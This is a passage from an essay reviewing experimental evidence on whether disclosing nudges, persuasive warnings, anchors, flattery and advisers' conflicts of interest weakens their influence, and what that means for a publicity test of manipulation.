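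This is weaker evidence than it may seem that the default's effect survives disclosure, because each group had only about 40 people. The warning about influence reduced the average donation by €0.75, but a rough 95 per cent interval runs from a reduction of about €2 to an increase of about €0.50. The undisclosed default had raised donations by €1.57, so the results are compatible with the warning removing all of that effect or none of it.

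### When disclosure makes the default stronger

Disclosure sometimes increases compliance. In an online experiment, Paunov, Wänke and Vogel (*Ethical defaults*, 2019) offered people a choice of studies of different lengths, all with the same pay, which covered five minutes of work. The preselected study lasted five to seven minutes, so anyone who kept it would be working partly for free.

Without a default, 22.2 per cent of participants chose this option, and 49.1 per cent did when it was preselected. When the researchers also explained how defaults generally affect people, 60.4 per cent chose it, which was not significantly higher. The share rose to 83.6 per cent when they said which option they wanted people to choose, and to 85.4 per cent when they said why. These figures exclude 46 of the 311 participants, who had answered questions about the instructions wrongly, but including them led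 to the same conclusions.

The survival ratio is above 2 for the last two disclosures. But telling people what you want them to do, or why it would help, is also a way of asking them to do it. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, a critical review of the field, calls the combination of default and disclosure a "double nudge". He describes a later experiment in which Paunov's team tested a disclosure statement separately from the default. The statement had its own effect, nominally larger than the default's. A ratio above 2 may therefore mean that a fairly weak default still worked and that the disclosure also worked as a request.

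How people learn about a default also affects whether they keep it. In *Transparency effects on policy compliance*, the same team found that fewer people opted out when the person who had set the default explained it than when participants imagined finding the same information themselves. In two later experiments with 364 people, more kept a default when the disclosure was voluntary than when it was legally required. People seem to reward candour, but the publicity test concerns what happens when people know about an influence, so it needs a way to inform them that does not also improve their opinion of the influencer.

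Schütze, Spitzer and Wichardt (2023), in *Nudging*, found that the effect of disclosure may depend on how long people take to decide. They asked 623 people to divide €10 between themselves and an environmental foundation, and paid out one decision in ten. When the form was preset to give everything away, 19 per cent left it that way. When it also included a statement that the preset amount had been chosen to maximise donations, 28 per cent did, or 26 per cent if the statement was in bold. Neither increase was statistically significant.

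Among the slower half of each group, though, the share rose from 13 per cent to about 30 per cent with either version of the statement, while among the faster half it stayed at about 25 per cent. Perhaps the slower people read the statement and were persuaded by it, while the faster ones skipped it. But reading an extra sentence takes time, so the disclosure may have changed who counted as slow. The researchers also found that slow deciders who were prone to reactance were more likely to abandon the default, so opposite reactions may partly cancel out in the average.

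The survival ratio is also of very little use for their experiment. People gave €4.13 on average with no default and €4.27 with the undisclosed one, so the undisclosed default had almost no effect. Average donations of about €4.90 after disclosure would give a ratio above 5.

### When disclosure makes the default weaker

Among the experiments on defaults with real stakes, Michaelsen found only one in which disclosure reduced compliance. In that experiment, Gråd, Erlandsson and Tinghög offered participants a 50-cent bonus and set the default to giving part of it to charity. Disclosure lowered the share who gave from 62 to 50 per cent.

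The share of the default's effect that disclosure removed depends on how many people would have given without a default. If 40 per cent would have, disclosure cut the effect from 22 percentage points to 10, a ratio of 0.45. If 10 per cent would have, it cut the effect from 52 points to 40, a ratio of 0.77.

An experiment in Japan in March 2024 found a larger drop in the default's effect. Researchers asked 2,791 people to make one of four hypothetical decisions, about ordering a low-salt meal, donating their organs, or having one of two vaccinations. Without a default, 58 per cent agreed to the option. With the box already ticked, 67 per cent did. The researchers then told the people who had seen the ticked box about the default and asked them to choose again with nothing ticked. 54 per cent agreed, slightly fewer than in the group without a default.

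Everyone who had seen a default learned that defaults are known to lead many people to choose the ticked option. Some also learned that the government had used the default for the public good, and others that a private party, such as a drug company in the vaccination cases, had used it for its own benefit. Among people who had accepted the default for COVID-19 vaccination, 12 per cent changed their minds after the basic explanation, 26 per cent after the government version, and 19 per cent after the drug company version. For the other vaccine, the figures were 7, 15 and 20 per cent. In the meal and organ donation cases, adding the source and motive made almost no difference.

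People were randomly assigned to versions of the disclosure, so the comparison between versions is fairly strong evidence that a disclosure's content matters. It is harder to tell how much disclosure itself weakened the default, because everyone who had seen a ticked box received some disclosure before choosing again. Without a group that received none, we cannot tell how many people would have changed their answers simply because the researchers asked twice and removed the tick. The group without a default had only 347 people and answered only once. Their 58 per cent is not reliably different from the final 54 per cent, so there is little reason to think disclosure made people less likely to agree than if there had been no default.

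Loewenstein and colleagues also had people choose again on a blank form, and a substantial part of the default's effect remained. They compared two groups who had started with opposite defaults and had both answered twice, so any general tendency to answer differently the second time would have left the gap between the groups roughly the same. The two experiments also differed in country, topic and wording, so the difference in results does not show that Japanese respondents are especially resistant to disclosed defaults.

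The following table compares the effects from the experiments that provide enough information.

| Experiment | What people learned | Effect undisclosed | Effect disclosed | Survival ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loewenstein and colleagues, comfort option | The default's presence, before choosing | 16.7 points | 9.5 points | 0.57 |
| Same experiment, second form | The default's presence, after choosing | 16.7 points | 11.0 points | 0.66 |
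| Steffel and colleagues, whipped cream | Its presence and intended effect | 94 points | 88 points | 0.94 |
| Bruns and colleagues, climate fund | Its possible influence | €1.57 | €0.82 | 0.52 |
| Same experiment | Its purpose | €1.57 | €1.25 | 0.80 |
| Same experiment | Both | €1.57 | €1.18 | 0.75 |
| *Ethical defaults*, longer study | How defaults work | 26.9 points | 38.2 points | 1.4 |
| Same experiment | Which option the researchers wanted | 26.9 points | 61.4 points | 2.3 |
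| Same experiment | Why they wanted it | 26.9 points | 63.2 points | 2.3 |
| Japanese experiment, all decisions | How defaults work, sometimes with source and motive | 9 points | −4 points | −0.4 |

These ratios are all for the same basic technique, yet they range from below zero to above 2. Chance explains some of the spread, especially in the climate experiment, but defaults don't have a fixed survival ratio that researchers could measure once and use to classify them.

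### What the pooled studies found

*‘Fear of the Light’?*, a 2023 meta-analysis by Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, combined 114 comparisons between disclosed and undisclosed nudges from 19 studies and found no clear difference. The estimate was 0.04 standard deviations in favour of disclosure, which is close to zero, and it combined people's choices with their opinions of the nudge.

The updated version, *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025), separates these and covers 23 publications and 15,855 participants. For actual choices, disclosed nudges did slightly better than undisclosed ones, by 0.12 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.01 to 0.23). That difference would put the average person in the disclosed group at about the 55th percentile of the undisclosed group.

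This small advantage may not be real. Smaller studies tended to report larger benefits from disclosure, which can happen when unwelcome results go unpublished. Two standard corrections for this moved the estimate slightly below zero, to −0.09 and −0.04, while a third raised it to 0.40. In preregistered comparisons, where researchers had publicly recorded their plans in advance, the estimate was only 0.04. I think disclosure has not been shown to strengthen nudges on average, and a large average loss looks unlikely in the kinds of experiments researchers have run.

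The main estimate also differs slightly from the survival ratio, because it compares a disclosed nudge with an undisclosed one but doesn't measure how much either changed what people would have done anyway. If a nudge never worked, disclosing it would make no difference, and the comparison would suggest perfect survival. In a separate check using only studies that included a group with no nudge, Bruns and colleagues found that disclosed and undisclosed nudges had similar effects, and the apparent advantage of disclosure disappeared.

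The average covers a narrow range of situations. Defaults account for 103 of the 117 effects in the newer analysis, and only two studies took place in the field. Most of the others were online experiments with small or imaginary stakes. Many asked people to give to charity, protect the environment or help with research, goals few participants would object to. When Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Kantorowicz used information about other people's choices to steer participants towards a risky lottery, disclosure made the nudge less effective.

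Michaelsen points out that the researcher usually does the nudging in these experiments. The most common task is to answer extra survey questions for little or no pay, and participants often come from online panels where researchers approve their work. A participant who learns that the researcher wants a particular answer may go along with it to stay on good terms. A disclosed default might be much less effective for a company selling insurance, because customers do not depend on its approval.

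### Did people understand the disclosure?

According to Michaelsen, researchers have seldom checked whether a disclosure made people more aware of the nudge. In several studies that did check, only about half the participants or fewer could correctly answer simple multiple-choice questions about the nudge.

People may also notice a default without being told about it. In one study of students, 71 per cent noticed an undisclosed default, and most of them recognised it as an attempt to influence them. In two experiments by van Rookhuijzen and colleagues, about a third of participants noticed a preselected option when it was not disclosed, and almost 60 per cent did when the researchers pointed it out. The two groups therefore differed much less in awareness than intended.

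This overlap can make an influence look much more robust than it is. Suppose a default makes people who do not notice it 30 percentage points more likely to choose an option, and has no effect on people who do notice it. If a third of people notice it without disclosure, the average effect is 20 points. If 60 per cent notice it with disclosure, the average effect is 12 points. The survival ratio would be 0.6, even though the default has no effect on people who are aware of it.

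Some of the evidence is better than this. Most of the tenants in Steffel and colleagues' experiments knew which amenities were the default, and Michaelsen cites a few studies in which people who were aware of a default behaved much like everyone else. But this is a low standard, because a person could know which box was ticked without understanding how the tick might affect their decision.

Michaelsen concludes that telling people about a nudge generally does not make it less effective, but that we know much less about what happens when people are actually aware of it. He adds that if disclosure made people strongly object to nudges, we would probably have seen it in the existing experiments. That seems right for small donations and optional surveys, but less certain for expensive or controversial decisions, which the experiments have hardly tested.

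### Good advice or inertia?

If a default still worked on people who fully understood it, one reason might be that they treat it as a recommendation. *Ethical defaults* describes earlier work by McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein, who found that people can tell when an option has been made easier to choose and infer that whoever set the default wants them to choose it. If an employer preselects a pension plan, a new employee may reasonably think that someone who knows more about pensions considered it suitable. Disclosure makes that recommendation explicit, which gives her no reason to ignore it.

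This kind of influence can be close to legitimate persuasion, but only if the recommendation deserves trust. If the employer chose the plan because the provider paid a commission, the employee's inference would be wrong. Telling her about the commission might correct the mistake, but telling her that the plan is preselected would not.

Inertia could also explain why a default still works after people are told about it. A subscription that renews automatically and takes an hour on the phone to cancel can keep customers who know exactly how it works, because knowing does not make cancelling easier. The default works as well on them as on the employee, although they have found no reason to think the subscription is good for them.

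People's tendency to compare other options against the preselected one could also survive disclosure. They would think about the decision, but their thinking would be lopsided. Steffel and colleagues compare this to a visual illusion. Under the publicity test, this is more troubling than a recommendation, because the default may distort people's reasoning without giving them any information.

The survival ratio could be the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, researchers have to vary both what people know about the default and the reason it might work. Telling people the default was chosen at random should remove its value as a recommendation. Requiring everyone to make an active choice should remove most of the effect of inertia, and asking for reasons on both sides should weaken the pull of the preselected option.

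The end-of-life experiment combined two of these changes. Everyone knew that other participants had received the opposite default, so the ticks were not a medical recommendation. The second form had nothing ticked, so keeping the earlier answer took as much effort as changing it. The original ticks still affected people's choices. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that the default may have changed how people thought about the treatments, that they may not have bothered to reconsider, or that they wanted to appear consistent. None of these explanations would make a randomly assigned tick a good reason for a patient to prefer a feeding tube.

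## Does forewarning weaken all persuasion, or only the bad kind?

Unlike a ticked box, a speech gives people something to argue with. Someone who knows that a speaker will try to change her mind can think of objections before he starts. Psychologists have studied forewarning since the early 1960s, mostly as a way to help people resist persuasion, and it generally helps. But if a warning weakens sound arguments as much as it weakens tricks, a smaller effect after disclosure is little evidence that the influence was manipulative.

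### Time to prepare

*Warning, Distraction, and Resistance to Influence* (1965), by Jonathan Freedman and David Sears, reports one of the best-known early experiments. High school students heard a talk arguing that teenagers should not be allowed to drive, a view few of them shared. Some students learned the topic and the speaker's position ten minutes ahead, some two minutes ahead, and others only as the talk was about to begin. The researchers also asked half the students to concentrate on what the speaker said and the other half, as a mild distraction, on his personality.

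The earlier students were warned, the less the talk changed their opinions. Students who concentrated on the speaker's personality were somewhat easier to persuade. Everyone knew what the speaker would argue by the time the talk began, so knowing this cannot explain why earlier warnings produced more resistance. This suggests that the students warned earlier used the extra time to prepare.

The effect of the delay was probably modest. Wood and Quinn, in *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (2003), a review of forewarning research, estimated that the talk moved students 0.16 standard deviations towards the speaker when the warning came at the last moment, and 0.09 when it came earlier. Neither figure is reliably different from zero. They also combined this experiment with two others that varied the delay, all on topics the audience cared about, and found that having two to ten minutes to prepare increased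 resistance by 0.34 standard deviations.

### What people think while they wait

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo looked more closely at what people do between a warning and the message. In *Forewarning, Cognitive Responding, and Resistance to Persuasion* (1977), they warned college students that they were about to hear a case for something most students would dislike, such as a compulsory exam covering their whole degree. Before the message began, the students spent a few minutes writing down their thoughts. The researchers then counted the thoughts for and against the proposal. "I already have enough exams" would count against it, "it might make my degree worth more" would count in favour, and an unrelated thought such as "I'm hungry" would count as neither.

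Warned students wrote down objections before hearing the argument. After hearing the speaker argue for the proposal, they were less favourable to it than students who had received neither a warning nor a message, by about 0.75 standard deviations in each of two experiments. The survival ratio would therefore be negative.

The second experiment included students who received no warning but had to list their thoughts about the topic before the message. They resisted it too, although they did not know that anyone was about to influence them. Thinking about the proposal in advance was enough to produce resistance, which is evidence against explaining resistance as a reaction to being influenced.

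A warning can also work without naming the topic. In a 1979 experiment, Petty and Cacioppo told some students only that a recorded message was meant to persuade them. These students could not prepare objections because they did not know the message would propose a new exam, but it still persuaded them less than it persuaded unwarned students, by 0.50 standard deviations. Most of the difference came from students who believed the exam would affect them personally. When warned, these students listed more objections after the message, which suggests that the warning made them argue with the speaker as they listened.

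Asking people to list their thoughts can prompt thoughts they would not otherwise have had. A student who would have spent the wait daydreaming may come up with three objections because she was asked to write something down. Those objections then help her resist, so the measure itself causes part of the effect.

### Resistance to messages that arrive

Wood and Quinn combined the experiments in two meta-analyses, one of studies that measured opinions after the message and one of studies that measured them after the warning but before the message. All the warnings were about messages that argued against what the audience already thought.

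After the message, warned people were less persuaded than unwarned people in 14 of 17 studies. The average difference was 0.38 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.28 to 0.48), which puts the average warned person at about the 35th percentile of the unwarned group. William Benoit's earlier meta-analysis of 12 studies found an effect of nearly the same size.

The content of the warning made little difference. Resistance was 0.45 standard deviations when people learned only that someone would try to persuade them, 0.42 when they learned only the topic and position, and 0.39 when they learned both. If reactance were the main cause, warnings of an intent to persuade should have produced clearly more resistance than the others, since they most obviously threaten a person's freedom to make up her own mind.

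Warnings reduced persuasion much more when the topic affected the audience. In six experiments that compared the two situations directly, the reduction was 0.92 standard deviations when the issue had immediate consequences for the audience and 0.01 when it did not. Two small experiments by Chen and colleagues found very large effects that raised the first figure considerably, and one of the six experiments found the opposite pattern. Still, in all six, warnings produced some resistance when the issue had immediate consequences.

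In three experiments, warnings no longer produced resistance when an unrelated task distracted people between the warning and the message. Presumably they still knew that someone was going to try to persuade them, but they had no chance to use that knowledge. A manipulative message could therefore still persuade people after being disclosed, simply because they were busy.

The table shows how the warning's effect depended on when researchers measured opinions. Positive numbers mean warned people were closer to the message's position than the comparison group was, and negative numbers mean they were further away.

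| Situation | After the warning, before the message | After the message |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | +0.37 | −0.38 |
| Topic with immediate consequences | −0.31 | −0.92 |
| Topic with few immediate consequences | +0.07 | −0.01 |
| Distracting task after the warning | +0.60 | +0.20 |
| Thought listing after the warning | −0.02 | −0.64 |

Messages usually kept some of their influence after a warning. In seven studies with a control group that received neither warning nor message, warned people who heard the message were 0.21 standard deviations closer to its position than the control group. Warnings removed about 0.38, so the effect without a warning would be roughly 0.59, which gives a survival ratio of about 0.36 (0.21/0.59). This ratio is crude because the 0.21 and the 0.38 come from largely different sets of studies.

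A few experiments made both comparisons, and we can work out approximate survival ratios for them from Wood and Quinn's data. The ratio is 0.61 for Fukada's 1986 experiment and 0.66 for Hass and Grady's 1975 experiment. It is 1.9 for Hollander's 1974 experiment on joining the Peace Corps, because the warned students were more persuaded than the unwarned ones. The topic meant little to the first-year students who took part. Forewarning, like default options, evidently has no fixed survival ratio.

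### Agreement before the message

The most surprising result is in the table's first row. When researchers asked for opinions after the warning but before the message, warned people had already moved towards the position they expected to hear, by 0.37 standard deviations on average.

This shift happened mostly when people expected to lose the argument. It was 0.71 standard deviations when the speaker was an expert and roughly zero when the speaker was another student. It was larger, at 0.88, when people heard that earlier audiences had found the message persuasive. When the topic had immediate consequences for them, people shifted in the opposite direction.

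Wood and Quinn think people agree early to avoid feeling gullible. Someone who expects an expert to change her mind can shift slightly toward the expert's view beforehand, then tell herself she more or less agreed already. Two other findings fit this explanation. When researchers in seven studies announced that the message had been cancelled, the shift almost disappeared. People who knew about a message but did not expect to hear it did not shift. The explanation is still an inference from the pattern of results, because few of the experiments measured what people were feeling.

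Early agreement can badly distort a survival ratio. Suppose support for a proposal starts at 40 on a 100-point scale, and a message raises it to 50 among people who were not warned. Among warned people, support drifts up to 46 while they wait, and the message raises it to 48. If a researcher takes the first rating just before the message, support rises by 2 points in the warned group and 10 in the other, so the ratio is 0.2. If she takes the first rating before the warning, the warned group's rise is 8 points and the ratio is 0.8.

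On a topic people care about, using a rating taken after the warning as the baseline makes the ratio too high instead. If the warning lowers support from 40 to 35 and the message then raises it to 42, a baseline of 35 gives a ratio of 0.7. The true ratio is 0.2, because people have moved only 2 points from where they started.

Taking the first rating before the warning solves this problem but leaves another. In the first example, warned people made 6 of their 8 points of movement before they had heard any argument. Because that movement did not come from reasons, it would be odd to count it as evidence that the argument still persuades people after disclosure. A researcher can't simply subtract it either, because early agreement may only bring forward a change the message would have caused anyway. In an experiment by McGuire and Millman, warned people moved 0.24 standard deviations before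 the message, but after reading it their opinions were no different from those of people who had read it without a warning.

Researchers could at least measure how much opinions shift before the message arrives by warning one group and then asking for its members' opinions. Members must still expect the message when they answer, because the shift fades once they learn that it is not coming.

### Resisting ordinary arguments

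Almost none of these experiments were designed to study manipulation. The messages were about teenage driving, university exams, bus and subway fares, annual X-rays for tuberculosis, and how hard it would be to find a cure for cancer. Most were ordinary one-sided arguments, like those in newspaper editorials. In some experiments the researchers did mislead people, for instance by telling students that their university was about to introduce a new exam, but that was part of the cover story, and the unwarned students heard it too.

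Resistance to these messages is therefore not evidence that they were manipulative. With a cut-off of 0.7 for the rough ratios above, the messages in Fukada's experiment and in Hass and Grady's would both fail, though nothing in the review suggests that either relied on a trick. The ratio would be the same whether the warned audiences were unfair to the speaker or had good reason to discount someone presenting only one side.

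Wood and Quinn also checked whether the strength of a message's arguments predicted how much a warning weakened it, and found no significant relationship. This is weak evidence, since it comes from only 17 studies, and a weak argument is not necessarily manipulative. But if warnings weakened only bad arguments, we might have expected to see some sign of it here.

These experiments usually tested one message at a time, so they could hardly have shown that warnings act selectively. To test that, researchers have to give the same people, or comparable groups, both legitimate and illegitimate appeals and see whether a warning weakens one kind more than the other.

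### Learning to spot a fake expert

Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues did this with advertisements in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002). They taught students to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate uses of authority to sell a product. An advertisement's use of authority was legitimate if it showed a real expert talking about his or her own field, and illegitimate if the supposed expert was, for example, an actor in a white coat or a celebrity with no special knowledge of the product.

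After the lesson, advertisements with fake authorities became less persuasive and those with real ones became more persuasive. The survival ratio would be below 1 for the illegitimate appeals and above 1 for the legitimate ones, as the hypothesis behind the publicity test predicts. In a second study, the students also resisted advertisements that had not appeared in the lesson, some time later and outside the laboratory.

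The third study dealt with people's belief that advertising fools only others. Sagarin and colleagues had some students rate an advertisement that used a fake authority, then pointed out that the students had just found it convincing. This produced the most resistance to the deceptive advertisements. They concluded that people resist an appeal when they see it as unduly manipulative and also accept that it could work on them. Disclosing a tactic usually convinces people only that it is manipulative. A reader who learns how countdown clocks work may agree that they are manipulative but assume that she would never fall for one.

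This is the best evidence in the older research that disclosure can separate good influence from bad, but the lesson did more than reveal a tactic. It also gave students a rule for telling acceptable uses of authority from unacceptable ones. By presenting real experts as trustworthy, it may also have encouraged students to believe them, which would explain why the legitimate advertisements became more persuasive. A bare warning that "advertisers use authority figures to persuade you" contains no such rule and might have weakened both kinds of advertisement.

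The researchers also classified the advertisements by spokesperson rather than by claim, but whether the speaker is a genuine dentist or an actor doesn't determine whether a claim about toothpaste is accurate. They also had to decide which advertisements were illegitimate before they measured anything. Their results therefore show that well-informed people respond differently to appeals already known to differ, but not that people's responses can reveal which appeals are manipulative.

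### Inoculation against the next argument

Research on inoculation is larger than research on forewarning, but has the same gap. John Banas and Stephen Rains combined the results in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (2010). In a typical experiment, people read a warning and a few rebutted arguments against one of their opinions, and later read a full attack on it. Inoculated people held on to their opinions better than people with no preparation, by 0.43 standard deviations, and better than people who had only read arguments in favour of their view, by 0.22.

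Banas and Rains found that inoculation protected people about as well against new arguments as against those it had rebutted. Supporters of inoculation see this as a strength, since nobody can rebut every argument in advance. But it could also mean that people had become harder to persuade of anything on the subject. We need to know whether the new arguments were good before calling people's resistance to them an improvement.

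We can't tell from these experiments whether forewarning weakens all persuasion or only the bad kind, because the researchers counted all resistance to the attack messages as success. A person who ignored excellent evidence against her opinion would score as well as one who saw through a bad argument.

### Better judgement or more suspicion?

Misinformation researchers have addressed this problem more directly, using signal detection theory. Psychologists use the theory to study how people pick out a signal from noise, such as a tumour on a scan. It separates discrimination, or how well someone can tell two kinds of thing apart, from response bias, a general tendency to give one answer over the other.

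In a hypothetical test with 50 false headlines and 50 true ones, people with no training call 30 of the false headlines and 10 of the true ones false. Two groups then take different courses. Afterwards, both groups call 40 of the false headlines false, but the first group also calls 20 of the true ones false, while the second still calls only 10 of them false.

| | False headlines called false | True headlines called false | Discrimination (d′) |
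|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 1.1 |
| After the first course | 80% | 40% | 1.1 |
| After the second course | 80% | 20% | 1.7 |

The standard measure of discrimination, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), converts each percentage into a position on a bell curve and subtracts the second position from the first. For the untrained group this is 0.25 − (−0.84), or about 1.1. For the first course it is 0.84 − (−0.25), also about 1.1. That course made people more willing to say "false" but no better at telling true from false. The second course improved the judgement of people who took it.

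A test with only false headlines could not distinguish the two courses, since both raise the score from 60 to 80 per cent. Most forewarning experiments have the same limitation, because they show that people resisted a message but not how the same warning would have affected a better or worse one.

More suspicion can help if most of what people see is false, but if most of it is true, suspicion leads them to reject many true claims. Suppose someone reads 1,000 headlines, of which 50 are false. The first course would lead her to reject 10 more false headlines and 190 more true ones.

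### The dispute over inoculation games

In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (2023), Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed five studies of two popular online games, Bad News and Go Viral!, in which players learn the tricks of misinformation by spreading it in the game. The original studies had reported that players rated fake news as less reliable after playing. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argued that the games had made players more suspicious of news but no better at telling true from fake.

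Participants in these studies rated news items on a scale. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham tried every cut-off between "true" and "false" on that scale and plotted how many fake and true items fell on the "false" side of each. The resulting curve shows how well people separate the two kinds of news, whatever their general level of trust. When the true and fake items were comparable, the games had made players more inclined to rate everything as false, but no better at telling fake news from true.

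A later meta-analysis was more favourable to inoculation in general. Almog Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, analysed 33 experiments with about 37,000 participants. Inoculation improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news, and on average it did not make them more likely to call news unreliable regardless of whether it was. Sander van der Linden, a co-author, helped create Bad News, but the analysis used the kind of measure that the critics had asked for.

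The two results are compatible. The meta-analysis covers many more experiments and other kinds of training, such as short videos, and an average improvement does not mean that every game or test showed one. Still, the average improvement makes it hard to argue that inoculation in general only makes people more suspicious. Other ways of fighting misinformation may do worse. Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, and found that all of them lowered belief in accurate information as well as false information.

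Good inoculation, like Sagarin's lesson, shows people what bad persuasion looks like and how it differs from good persuasion. A bare warning that someone is going to try to persuade you gives you a reason to look for faults but no help in recognising them, so there is less reason to expect it to weaken bad persuasion more than good. None of the studies in the signal detection analysis tested a bare warning with honest and dishonest arguments, so their results do not support using one.

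Telling true from false is also different from telling persuasion from manipulation. A true headline about a rare crime can be written to spread panic, and someone can argue for a false claim calmly and with reasons. In *Psychological Inoculation Improves Resilience Against Misinformation on Social Media* (2022), Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues came closer to testing the second distinction. They showed people short videos about manipulative techniques, such as scapegoating and false dilemmas, then asked them to judge social media posts that either used a technique or were neutral. People who had seen the videos were better at telling the manipulative posts from the neutral ones.

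That measures recognition, but the publicity test needs a measure of influence. Someone could correctly identify a post as scapegoating immigrants and still be a little more hostile to them after reading it.

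## Can a tactic keep working on people who recognise it?

The publicity test works only if people can resist an improper influence once they know about it. Experiments on arbitrary numbers, insincere compliments and biased advice suggest that they often can't. None of these influences gave people a good reason for what they did, so good reasons cannot explain why the effects persisted.

### A meaningless number

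Anchoring occurs when a number pulls a person's later estimate towards it, even if the number has nothing to do with the question. A shop can exploit this by printing an inflated "original price" above the real one. Anchoring suits a test of disclosure because researchers can make the number completely uninformative, whereas a preselected pension plan might be a sensible recommendation.

Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, gave psychology students a supposedly random identification number that always lay between 1928 and 1935. The students compared it with the number of physicians in the local phone book, then estimated how many physicians were listed. One experiment, with 408 students, tested whether warnings could prevent the identification number from influencing the estimates. Students in that experiment who received no number guessed 219 on average.

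Of the other students, one group received the number without a warning, and the rest read a warning. The basic version explained that a number in people's heads can influence their later answers, and included an example and a request not to let this happen. Other versions added that large numbers push estimates up, or named the identification number as the likely cause. Some students read the warning before they saw the number, and others only after they had given an estimate, which they could then change.

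Every group that saw the number guessed significantly higher than 219. Students who gave an estimate before reading any warning averaged 745, while the groups told early on that the number would push their answers up averaged between 487 and 539. After subtracting 219 from each average, the survival ratio is roughly 0.5 to 0.6. Guesses varied so much that the differences between these groups could be due to chance, so the true ratio may be higher. The measured ratio is already close to the 0.61 and 0.66 for ordinary arguments in Fukada's and Hass and Grady's forewarning experiments, so no cut-off could reliably separate this meaningless number from those arguments.

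The students did try to correct their answers. Those who had averaged 745 lowered their estimates after the warning, but not by enough. Wilson and colleagues also told one group, falsely, that large numbers push estimates down. That group averaged 641, reliably more than the groups that had heard the truth. The students apparently could not tell which way the number was shifting their estimates, so they relied on what the researchers told them. They may also have been trying to give the answers the researchers seemed to want, although their responses were anonymous.

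Most students thought the number had barely affected them. On a nine-point scale where 5 meant no effect, they rated its influence on themselves at 5.23 and on other people at 5.53. Even those who reported no effect gave an average estimate of 365 physicians. The warnings changed what students believed about other people's susceptibility but not about their own. Similarly, Sagarin's students thought that deceptive advertising worked only on others.

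Giving people a reason to try harder did not help either. In a smaller experiment with 58 students, Wilson and colleagues offered a restaurant dinner for the most accurate answer, and the anchor still had its usual effect. Around the same time, Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson found that paying people did not reduce anchoring.

Later work suggests that warnings help with some anchors. Epley and Gilovich (2005), in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring*, distinguished anchors that people supply themselves from those that someone gives them. A person who wonders when vodka freezes may start from the freezing point of water and work downwards. In an experiment with only 48 people, a warning led them to adjust further from anchors they supplied themselves, but not from anchors given in the question, such as the year in "Was the telephone invented before or after 1920?"

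Epley and Gilovich explained the difference by proposing that people adjust deliberately from their own anchors, whereas an anchor from someone else biases their thinking in a way that effort does not correct. The claim about deliberate adjustment is now in dispute, because *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust from anchors in a single direction. The publicity test concerns anchors supplied by a persuader, and warnings did not weaken the effect of those.

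### Compliments that nobody believes

People can see through flattery much more easily than anchoring. When a department store writes to thousands of strangers to praise their dress sense, it cannot know how any of them dress, and it obviously wants them to shop there.

Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta tested this kind of flattery in *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010). According to their university, HKUST, 55 students in one study read a blatantly flattering leaflet from a fictional department store. The researchers measured the students' instant reactions to the store and their more considered opinions. Three days later they asked the students again about the store and whether they would buy from it.

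The students discounted the compliments in their considered opinions, but their instant reactions were more favourable. The instant reactions also had more influence on what followed, according to the abstract in the American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals*. Chan and Sengupta concluded that flattery produces an immediate liking, which remains even when people see the ulterior motive and correct their stated opinion. Someone who laughs at the leaflet may still feel vaguely well disposed towards the store days later, when they are no longer thinking about why it praised them.

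The result of a disclosure experiment can depend on when and how researchers ask for people's opinions. The influence may seem to have gone if researchers ask for a considered opinion straight away, but some of it may still be there if they ask for a quick reaction or wait a few days.

The study makes it plausible that flattery can still work on people who recognise it, but it doesn't show how much of the effect survives. All 55 students received obviously insincere flattery, so we cannot compare them with people who took the same compliments at face value. The sample is also small, and the students had no money at stake.

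### Advisers who admit their bias

Professionals often have to disclose conflicts of interest, for example when a financial adviser earns a commission on the fund she recommends. The client is then supposed to treat the advice with more caution.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this with people who estimated the value of the coins in a jar. They had a poor view of the jar but received advice from someone who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high, and in some of those cases the estimator was told about this conflict of interest.

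Disclosure failed because people discounted the biased advice too little and advisers exaggerated more. According to Cain and colleagues, advisers exaggerated more because they felt morally licensed to mislead someone who had been warned, and because they had a strategic reason to do so if they expected the other person to discount their advice.

Disclosure can hurt the client. Suppose she is estimating the money in a jar that holds $15. If her adviser keeps quiet about his bonus, he recommends $20 and she accepts it. If he has to disclose the bonus, he recommends $25, and she subtracts $3 and answers $22. She has recognised the bias and corrected in the right direction, but her answer is now $7 too high rather than $5.

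Someone who learns of an adviser's conflict of interest still doesn't know how much to discount the advice. Don Moore, one of the researchers, makes this point about medicine in *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*. A patient may reason that a company's payments probably influence her doctor, but she cannot tell how much.

The advisers' exaggeration also makes these experiments hard to use as a test of influence. If an adviser changes his behaviour after disclosure, the survival ratio reflects both his exaggeration and the client's scepticism.

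Later experiments have had mixed results. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, studied moral licence and strategic exaggeration and again found that disclosure could lead to more biased advice. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, also used coin jars, but gave the advisers reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

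Other researchers have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that many of those experiments are unrealistic because they make it obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor who has become biased towards a sponsor's drug may sincerely believe her advice, which makes it much harder for a patient to know what to discount. Cain is defending his own earlier findings, but the argument is reasonable.

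### When a disclosure becomes a request

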